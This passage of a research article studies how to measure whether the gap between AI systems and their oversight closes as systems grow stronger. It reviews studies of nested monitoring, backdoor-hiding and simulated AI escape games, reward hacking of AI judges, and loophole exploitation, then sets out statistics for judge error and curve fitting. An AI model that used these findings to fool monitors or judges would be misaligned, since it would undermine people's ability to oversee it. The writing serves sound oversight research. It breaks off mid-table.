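Damage doesn't always make auditing easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that one simple method of reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. A flaw may also be too weak to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models passed a preregistered check that they clearly showed their stated behaviour. If the other six rarely show it, a failed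 audit may be due as much to the model as to the auditor. Experimenters should run such a check before adding a model to the bank.

How realistic a flaw needs to be depends on the purpose of the game. *Three types of model organism*, another LessWrong post, classifies AuditBench's models as worst cases, meant to be harder to audit than real models. If that were true, auditing them successfully would be reassuring even if they were unrealistic. A commenter objected that this is only a hope, and model organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. The author replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the test is harder than reality. The traces and leaks are reasons to doubt that current model organisms are harder to audit than real models.

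A falling miss rate is therefore more convincing when it holds across several training methods, including ones the toolmakers have never seen. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also suggest looking for flaws that emerge from realistic training. Those would be more natural, but nobody would have a complete list of them, so there would be no way to count the auditor's misses.

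## Testing whether the gap reopens as the overseen system gets stronger

Most of the designs so far hold the overseen system's strength fixed while oversight effort grows. In practice, developers keep replacing the system with a stronger one, and checks that nearly closed the gap for the old system may leave a wide gap for the new one. Testing for this requires varying both oversight effort and the system's strength.

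### Reading two factors together

Suppose a researcher tests three systems, each stronger than the last, with up to three layers of checking. The gap is the percentage of tasks on which the system passes every check without doing what people wanted. Here are some invented results:

| | 0 layers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Second system | 30 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
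| Third system | 40 | 28 | 21 | 17 |

The gap falls along every row. But a developer who starts with no checks and adds one layer per generation moves diagonally through the table and sees gaps of 20, 18 and 21 points. In the first move, the stronger system adds 10 points to the gap and the new layer removes 12. In the second, the system adds another 10, but the new layer removes only 7.

The full table shows that the checks kept the gap from widening. Testing only the first system would suggest that the gap is converging. Following only the developer's releases would show a roughly constant gap, without revealing whether the checks had any effect.

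Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Measured in points, the first layer removes 10 from the first system's gap and 12 from the second's, so layers seem to work slightly better on the stronger system. Measured as a proportion, it cuts the gap by 50% for the first system, 40% for the second and 30% for the third, so layers seem to work worse on stronger systems. Both calculations are correct, so researchers who report an interaction should state which scale they used.

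A more practical summary is the number of layers needed to keep the gap at or below a chosen limit. For a limit of 10 points, the first system needs one layer, the second needs three, and the third needs more than three. The third system's layers remove 12, 7 and 4 points. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, its gap will level off at about 12 points, which is above the limit, however many layers are added.

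*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the same problem for whole organisations. It defines the oversight gap as the oversight a research process needs minus the oversight it gets, so the gap can widen even while an organisation's capacity for oversight grows.

### Oversight as a game with Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of both sides by treating oversight as a two-player game. One model, the Guard, is the overseer. The other, the Houdini, tries to get past it. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles, and each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict who will win:

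Chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ability, g. Their measure of g was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a curve with three parts:

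- Below a minimum ability g₁, models can't play the game, and the task rating stays at its lowest level.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the task rating rises in a straight line, by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, models play as well as the game allows, and the rating stays at its highest level.

All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, although some of the weaker models deviated from the curve.

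With so few models, a curve with four parameters could easily fit noise. Engels and colleagues therefore compared four versions: a straight line, a line with a flat bottom, a line with a flat top, and the full curve. They chose the version with the lowest Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters − log-likelihood)

An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it makes the observed data at least 2.7 times as likely. If the straight line has the lower AIC, the data show no clear plateau, but one could still exist among stronger models.

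The main study used four games:

| Game | What the Guard does | How ratings change with general ability | Oversight success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's is flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Both rise, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
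| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's is nearly flat | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is in general ability. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, so Debate is less safe than its lead over the other games suggests. According to the accompanying post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, although in the paper Debate levels off near 50%.

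### Why nested oversight has a best number of levels

The success rates in the table already assume that the overseer gets help. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Engels and colleagues divided the total gap in general ability, Δ, into n equal steps and multiplied the chances of success, since one failure breaks the chain. If both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, their formula becomes

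Overall success = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A) ÷ 400))]ⁿ

A is the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With Δ = 800 and A = 400:

| Levels (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at each level | 9% | 50% | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| Overall success | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% | 9% |

More levels make each step easier, but they also add chances to fail. This Guard wins only 91% of the time against a Houdini of equal ability, so even a very small step carries a failure risk of about 9%. Beyond four levels, the added risk outweighs the benefit of easier steps. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability (A = 0), a single level is best.

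In this model, adding levels of oversight lowers the failure rate from 91% to 67% but then raises it again, so it can't close the gap. A larger advantage A helps more, and Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the Guard and reward its improvement more than the Houdini's.

In the games where the Guard's rating rises faster, the best number of levels increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two levels are best over a middle range, but a single level becomes best again at larger gaps, where the Houdini has overtaken the Guard.

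### Testing the assumptions

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. Every success rate at a 400-point gap is therefore an extrapolation, made on the assumption that the fitted lines continue without a plateau. Today's models are also far stronger than the best one in the study, a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. A researcher could test the slopes by fitting the lines without the strongest models and checking how well they predict those models' results.

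A slope can also measure something other than skill at evading oversight. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to write a backdoor that passed the program's ordinary tests but produced a wrong answer on one chosen input. Stronger models succeeded at this more often, which explains the steep slope. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape the Guard. The slope may therefore flatten once every model can write a working backdoor.

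The multiplication rule assumes that failures at different levels are independent. If the same cases caused failures at every level, four levels with 76% success each would succeed together 76% of the time instead of 33%. The combined rate could also fall below 33% if a model passes its check with a small undetected flaw that makes it a worse overseer at the next level. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so we can't tell from their data which effect is larger.

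The games are also simplified. The Houdinis followed instructions to deceive but had no training against the Guards, and such training might have taught them the Guards' weaknesses. In Wargames, a third model decided whether an escape plan worked, and a plan it accepted might fail in a real company.

### Newer measurements of strength against strength

Experiments on ordinary tasks avoid some of these problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. On mathematics problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, one overseer, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

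Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then argue consistently from it. GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the solutions came from stronger models. A two-factor design can reveal this kind of interaction between the strength of the checker and the strength of the model being checked.

However, fewer errors can get through even when the detection rate falls, if the stronger model makes fewer of them. Suppose the weaker model is wrong on half the problems and the stronger one on a tenth. At the detection rates above, undetected errors would fall from 16% of all answers to about 8%. A study should report both the detection rate and the share of answers with undetected errors, because that share might fall while the overseer becomes nearly useless at recognising mistakes.

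Stronger systems can also do more honest work. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but it never reached zero. Detecting deliberate cheating may follow a different pattern. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), larger monitors were better at recognising when models had exploited loopholes in mathematics tasks, but stronger models were harder to catch. A 72-billion-parameter monitor did little better than a 14-billion-parameter one.

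Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, kept the overseer fixed and varied both the student and the method. A model with 1 billion parameters labelled multiple-choice questions for students from its own family, OLMo2. One method used a random selection of its labels. The other used a classifier that read the model's internal activations and selected the labels most likely to be correct. The shortfall is the student's accuracy after training on true labels minus its accuracy after training on the weak labels:

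| Student's size | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall with random labels | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Shortfall with selected labels | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With random labels, the gap widened as the student grew. Selecting the labels almost removed the gap, but the classifier needed true labels from a related test. In another model family, Qwen3, random labels left a gap of only 0.8 to 2.7 points, with no upward trend, so the widening may depend on the models.

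Uzunoğlu and colleagues also turned each trained student into the next teacher. As the students grew, this chain worked better than training them directly on the weakest teacher's labels. The chain is a working example of nested training, though none of the models was trying to deceive its teacher.

### Whether the distance or the judge matters more

Most of these results could reflect either the distance between the overseer and the overseen system or the overseer's own ability. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small models on mathematics with different AI judges. The table gives results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family late in training. On its scale, zero means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before training, and one means it accepts them all.

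| | 1.5-billion judge | 3-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion model in training | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1.5-billion model in training | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Tripling the size of the model in training changed the result much less than using a larger judge did. In a planned comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model, both in size and in measured skill, yet the 0.5-billion model fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner.

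This suggests that the judge's own ability matters, regardless of its lead over the model. But Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers that are clearly weaker than the system.

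*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* covers that case more directly. Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model started slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic delayed the drop in accuracy and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained with true labels.

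When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, but an extra round of debate compensated. Extra oversight effort can therefore offset a larger difference in strength, at least over the range they tested. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing long critiques.

### Shared mistakes as models improve

Layers of checking help less if the overseer makes the same mistakes as the system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models more often chose the same wrong answer when they were individually more accurate or came from the same developer. Question difficulty explains little of this trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where similarity between models increased only slightly on harder questions.

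The effect on oversight follows from the formula for shared errors given earlier. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. If both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, this simplifies to

Coverage = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

With error rates of 10%, increasing the correlation from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers coverage from 67.5% to 45%. Halving both error rates then raises coverage only to 47.5%. Shared errors still fall by about half because both models make fewer mistakes, but the second model misses just over half of the first model's remaining mistakes.

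More overseers don't solve this problem if they resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes in such a panel is approximately

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. If the correlation rises with each generation, the panel could be worth fewer independent votes each year even as developers add judges.

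However, an overseer may not need to be as capable as the system it oversees. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), strong models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The right baseline is a checker that accepts every step. Its score would equal the share of correct steps, so a higher score is evidence of real checking.

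### Controls for a two-factor experiment

Each system needs the same opportunity to exploit the overseer. Otherwise, a stronger system with more training or attempts will appear harder to oversee for reasons unrelated to its strength. In Google DeepMind's experiment, debate used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower learning could therefore explain part of the model's delay in exploiting the judge. Comparing peak accuracy reduces this problem. A better design would measure every system at several levels of optimisation pressure and compare the curves.

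All systems should also face the same tasks, with the same gold labels. Both the system and the overseer must be able to succeed or fail at these tasks. The overseer looks better than it is if the system can't produce a convincing wrong answer, as in Backdoor Code, and it has no errors to catch if every system already does the task perfectly.

Training on true labels helps check whether the task is too hard for a model to learn. Wang found that it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could improve but didn't when trained on the judge's reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the AI judges may have had little to do with the judges.

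The overseer's information and instructions need to stay fixed too, because they can matter more than its strength. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked monitors whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. In one test, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, but nine AI monitors averaged 60.9% accuracy, and the more capable ones had no clear advantage. Telling the monitors what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

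Xu also tested leaks that looked like ordinary answers. Giving monitors a rule for comparing values left them at 50.4%, because they had no true value to compare. With the true value but no rule, they reached 68.2%, and with both they reached 100%. An experiment that added only one would have greatly underestimated the effect of adding both.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple difference. With 1,000 independent tasks in each cell of the first table, the two-point interaction between the first two systems has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even the rise from 18 to 21 along the developer's path has a standard error of 1.8 points. As with planted exploits, using the same tasks in every cell usually improves precision.

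## Measurement errors that look like a plateau or like convergence

Experts can rarely label every output, so researchers often have an AI judge count the errors. The judge's mistakes can make a closing gap look fixed, or the reverse. Testing more tasks reduces random noise but does not correct these mistakes.

Two numbers describe a judge that decides whether each output contains an error. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. Together they determine what the researcher sees:

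Measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

### How false alarms create a floor

Suppose a judge catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs, while the system it judges steadily improves:

| True error rate | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | 18.4% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Share of flagged outputs with a real error | 87% | 58% | 21% | 5% |

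The true rate falls a hundredfold, but the measured rate levels off just above 3%. A researcher who saw only the second row would mistake the judge's false alarm rate for a floor in the true rate. By the end, 19 of every 20 flags are wrong, so a developer who trained the system on them would mostly be penalising good work.

The same judge understates high error rates, because at those rates it misses more errors than it falsely reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true error rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel, which is 13% for this judge.

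*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many attacks on chat models seem more successful than they are because judges label harmless answers as harmful.

### How missed errors imitate convergence

Now suppose the judge raises no false alarms, but the system replaces obvious errors with ever subtler ones:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
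| Errors the judge catches | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Measured error rate | 18% | 12% | 6% |

The measured rate falls by two thirds even though the system is as unreliable as before. Training against a judge can cause this, because it rewards errors the judge misses. It can also happen without such training when the system is stronger, as when a mathematics judge caught far fewer of a stronger model's mistakes.

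Researchers therefore need to measure sensitivity again in every round, using that round's outputs. The gold labels have to include outputs the judge accepted, since labelling only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. Researchers have to label more outputs as errors become rarer. At a true error rate of 5%, a random sample of 500 outputs contains about 25 errors, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Planted errors would supply more cases, but they may be easier for the judge to catch than natural ones.

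The false alarm rate can also change with task difficulty. In the mathematics comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution, and their own answer was wrong more often on hard problems. Moving to harder tasks between rounds could therefore raise the measured error rate by itself.

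Sometimes the judge changes because a developer installs a newer version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in the main comparison, though its written comments still differed between proposals.

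Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on known items before switching to a new judge. If only the average has moved, a researcher can recalibrate the scores. If the ranking has changed, the old outputs need rescoring. If the scores have bunched together, the new judge shouldn't be used for that task. The known items should resemble ordinary outputs, since the newer Gemma model looked clearly stricter on a specially built set but not on the wider pool.

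### Correcting for known judge error

If the judge's two error rates are known, a researcher can solve the first equation for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening:

True rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

For the measured rate of 3.8% in the first table, this gives (3.77 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 1%, so the false floor disappears.

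The correction fails if the error rates are out of date. In the second example, dividing round 3's 6% by the original sensitivity of 90% gives 6.7%, while dividing by the current 30% gives the true 20%.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. If the true error rate is 20% and the true false alarm rate is 3%, overestimating the false alarm rate by one point lowers the corrected error rate by about one point when the judge's sensitivity is 90%, and by about three points when it is 30%.

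The result can be negative. If the judge happens to flag only 2.5% of outputs, subtracting a false alarm rate of 3% gives −0.5 percentage points. Researchers usually report zero in such cases, which can look like a closed gap unless they also give the interval around it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one model's error rates for another can reverse a comparison between them. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points worse. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval for Gemma then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

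A developer who calibrates a judge in round 1 and reuses the result in round 4 takes the same shortcut, since training has produced a different model by then. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

### Combining a few gold labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and false alarms separately. Experts label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

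Gold rate in sample + w × (judged rate in large set − judged rate in sample)

In ordinary PPI, the weight w is 1. Suppose experts find errors in 5.2% of 500 outputs, while the judge flags 7.2% of those 500 and 6.9% of another 10,000. The judge's higher rate on the 500 suggests that they contain slightly more errors than usual, so PPI lowers the estimate from 5.2% to 4.9%. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, chooses w to make the estimate as precise as possible and lowers w when the judge is less informative.

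Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of these methods. Applied to the judge from the first table, with 500 gold labels and 10,000 other judged outputs, they give these standard errors in percentage points:

| True error rate | Gold labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
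| 5% | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The judge's labels help a great deal at first, but hardly at all once errors are rare. At a true error rate of 1%, ordinary PPI and Rogan–Gladen are less precise than using the gold labels alone. The last row is only approximate, since 500 outputs would contain about five errors, but it suggests that researchers need more gold labels to confirm that a gap has closed than to track its early decline.

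PPI can give wrong estimates if the gold labels come from a different population. Suppose a researcher labels outputs only in round 1, when the true error rate is 20% and the judge reports 18.4%. PPI then adds 1.6 points to the judge's figure in every later round. If the true rate falls to 1% and the judge reports 3.8%, PPI returns 5.4%. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen remains accurate under this kind of change, provided the judge still catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of correct outputs. Collecting gold labels for a new random sample in every round protects both methods.

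PPI also needs the labels and the final score to describe the same unit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI for cases where people label individual documents but the score describes a whole search.

### What a count of zero shows

When a test finds no errors at all, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still produce no errors in n attempts at least 5% of the time. That gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

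Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The patched KernelBench grader stopped all 133 known attacks, so the bound is about 2.2% if the attacks were independent. But Zhong and colleagues based the attacks on only 15 published strategies. If a patch that blocks one attack tends to block every attack using the same strategy, the test contains closer to 15 independent observations. The bound for a new strategy is then about 18%, if new strategies resemble the published ones.

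The zeros in later rounds don't tighten the bound, because they come from the same submissions. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 independent attempts.

A count of zero errors is even weaker evidence when the judge misses some errors. If a judge finds no errors in 300 outputs, the rate of errors it can detect is probably below 1%. But if it catches only 30% of errors, the true error rate could still be about 3.3%.

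### When a gap counts as closed

A small enough study will rarely find a statistically significant difference between two scores, even when they differ. Researchers often take the lack of a significant difference to mean that the scores are the same. To show that a gap has closed, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as two points either side of zero, and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. The standard method, two one-sided tests, uses a 90% interval.

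Suppose the proxy score is one point above the gold score, and the two disagree on 10% of outputs:

| Outputs with gold labels | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Closed to within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.2 to 6.2 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |

Only the largest study detects a gap, and it is also the only one that shows the gap is small enough to count as closed.

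The number of gold labels needed depends on the disagreement rate d and the margin m. For an 80% chance of passing the test when the true gap is zero, it is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d ÷ m²

With 10% disagreement and a two-point margin, this comes to about 2,100 outputs. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The tables in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) use a similar formula, but with 0.842 in place of 1.282. That gives only about a 60% chance of passing, because the estimate can fall outside the margin on either side. The sample sizes in the tables should therefore be nearly 40% larger.

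Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed AI model was equivalent to the original, and none used a margin set in advance. Equal averages can hide differences. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, the two models got different questions right. A study of the oversight gap should therefore report the disagreement rate as well as the difference in scores.

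The margin should reflect how much error would matter in use. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying it to a practical requirement instead of picking a round number. If nobody set a margin in advance, researchers can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the tightest margin the data support, so that readers can decide whether it is close enough. In the table, that margin would be 2.6 points with 1,000 outputs and 1.8 with 4,000.

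### An audit whose result changed with the definition

All of these methods assume that researchers agree on what counts as an error. In June 2026, the first version of Rajan's audit reported that 28.6% of 49 coding tasks were hackable, meaning that an AI attacker could pass their tests with a wrong patch. Later versions applied stricter checks to the same attacks:

| What counts as a hack | Hackable tasks | Rate |
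|---|---|---|
| Any patch by the attacker that passes the tests | 14 | 28.6% |
| The patch also behaves differently from the reference solution | 11 | 22.4% |
| A human reader also calls it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| It behaves differently on a case described in the bug report | 4 | 8.2% |

These results would look like convergence if they came from four rounds of oversight, even though neither the tests nor the attacks changed. A patch that differs from the reference may be wrong on cases the bug report doesn't mention, but it may also be a valid alternative, so the strictest definition isn't necessarily the best.

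Three tasks dropped out after the first row because the attacker had submitted the correct fix instead of an exploit. This happened more often with a newer attacker that couldn't see the reference solution; 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix. Counting passing patches as exploits without checking them could create a false floor, because an attacker that sometimes solved the task would still appear to beat even perfect tests.

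The audit's repairs had the opposite problem. In one run, an AI judge concluded that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Many of the new tests rejected the correct fix as well as the exploit. A developer relying on the judge would have thought the gap was nearly closed. Across all runs, 30 of the 61 verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong.

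Software bugs also made the results harder to interpret. One checking script applied whatever parts of an exploit fitted the code, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. An exploit may fail only because parts of it are missing, which looks the same as a successful repair. Rajan replaced the script with one that reports an error unless the whole exploit applies.

Researchers who tighten a definition or fix a script partway through an experiment should rescore the saved outputs from every earlier round before comparing rounds.

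## Fitting curves and estimating where the gap levels off

Once the scores are corrected and comparable, a researcher has a gap and a standard error for each round. Whether the gap is converging depends on rounds that nobody has run yet. To answer from the existing rounds, the researcher has to fit a curve and extend it, but curves that later diverge widely can pass through the same early points.

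### Five candidate curves

| Curve | Gap after round k | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| Power law to zero | a ÷ kᵇ | 0 |
| Power law with a floor | f + a ÷ kᵇ | f |
| Exponential with a floor | f + a × r^(k − 1) | f |
| S-shaped curve with a floor | f + (g − f) ÷ (1 + (k ÷ m)ᵇ) | f |
| Power law with a later rise | a ÷ kᵇ + s × (rounds after round c) | Rises if s is positive |

In a power law, each doubling of effort removes the same proportion of the gap above the floor (29% when b = 0.5). In an exponential curve, each round removes the same proportion, so the gap shrinks much faster until it levels off. An S-shaped curve starts near g, falls slowly at first, gets halfway to the floor at round m and then levels off. The last curve has a break at round c, after which the gap grows by an extra s per round. An error rate can't rise forever, so this curve only describes a limited number of rounds.

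The choice between a power law and an exponential can reflect a belief about how many kinds of error there are. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, model a system that learns each feature of its data the first time it sees it. The remaining loss follows a power law if the data has endlessly many, ever rarer features, but eventually falls exponentially if the number of features is finite. Oversight may behave similarly if checks fix each kind of error the first time it turns up.

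The floor, f, determines whether the gap closes completely or levels off above zero. The first curve has no f, so fitting it assumes that the floor is zero. The exponent b also matters because halving the part of the gap above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as many rounds, which is four times as many with b = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many with b = 0.1. A gap with b = 0.1 converges mathematically, but too slowly for a developer to see it happen in practice.

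### Two curves that agree for eight rounds

Here are two invented curves for the share of outputs with an undetected error. The first goes to zero and the second levels off at 0.15.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 ÷ √k | 0.400 | 0.283 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.532^(k − 1) | 0.400 | 0.283 | 0.188 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

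Over the first eight rounds, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.012. With 400 gold labels and an error rate of 0.2, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or 0.02, so data from any single early round isn't enough to tell them apart. A developer who wants to reduce the gap to 0.06 will get there by round 45 on the first curve but never on the second.

Combining the early rounds doesn't help much. With 400 labels in each of the eight rounds, or 3,200 in total, the curves are still only about 1.2 standard errors apart. At round 50, 400 labels separate them by more than five standard errors. Matching that separation would take about 65,000 labels from the first eight rounds. Even this comparison overstates how useful the early rounds are, because it assumes that the researcher knows both curves exactly and only has to choose between them.

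Running 50 rounds may be too expensive, but the curves are already 2.8 standard errors apart by round 16. If labels cost more than training, the researcher can save every version of the system and label only those from rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that, for predicting a language model's loss from its size, a few well-separated sizes should be more informative than many similar ones.

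Before fitting a curve, it is useful to check whether the gap's slope changes on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law that falls to zero is a straight line on this graph, so its slope is constant. The first curve falls with a slope of 0.50 throughout. The second curve's slope shrinks from 0.59 between rounds 2 and 4 to 0.29 between rounds 4 and 8 and 0.03 between rounds 8 and 16. A shrinking slope suggests a floor, but with 400 labels per round, the slope between rounds 4 and 8 has a standard error of about 0.23.

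### Weights, seeds and dependent rounds

The usual way to fit a curve is to take the difference between each measured gap and the curve, divide it by that gap's standard error, square it, and add up the results. This total is called the misfit below, and the best curve has the smallest misfit. Dividing by the standard error gives precise rounds more influence than noisy ones. The researcher should decide before fitting whether the untrained system counts as round 0 or round 1, because moving the starting point changes the shape of a power law.

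Runs of the same oversight process with different random seeds end up with different gaps, which adds to the error from label noise. Suppose the gaps vary across runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single run with 400 labels then estimates the process's average gap with a standard error of about 0.036. Using ten times as many labels in that run reduces the standard error only to 0.031, but averaging five runs with 400 labels each reduces it to 0.016.

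The rounds within a run aren't independent either. If a policy goes wrong in round 3, the effects carry into rounds 4 and 5, so several points can drift away from the true curve together and easily look like a plateau. The simplest remedy is to treat each run as one observation. To get an interval for the floor, the researcher can use bootstrapping, which means drawing whole runs at random with replacement, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times.

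If an experiment has only one long run, a time-series model can help separate lasting changes from measurement noise, but it can't show how a second run would have turned out. *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026) takes this approach with microbiome data, using a model in which a quantity fluctuates but tends to return to an average.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a worked example of most of these steps in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained AI agents on increasing numbers of environments, tasks or attempts per task, with three seeds at each amount, and fitted a power law with a floor to the negative logarithm of the success rate. They weighted each point by the variation between seeds and bootstrapped over both seeds and points. Resampling individual points was reasonable because each came from a separate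 training run, which isn't true of successive oversight rounds. Three seeds are very few for setting weights, since a standard error estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by half.

### Profiling the floor

A single best estimate of the floor doesn't show how many other values fit almost as well. To find them, the researcher profiles the floor by fixing it at a series of values, refitting everything else each time, and recording the misfit.

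Suppose the measured gaps in rounds 1 to 8 happened to lie exactly on the first curve, 0.40 ÷ √k, with 400 labels per round. Profiling a power law with a floor then gives:

| Assumed floor | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
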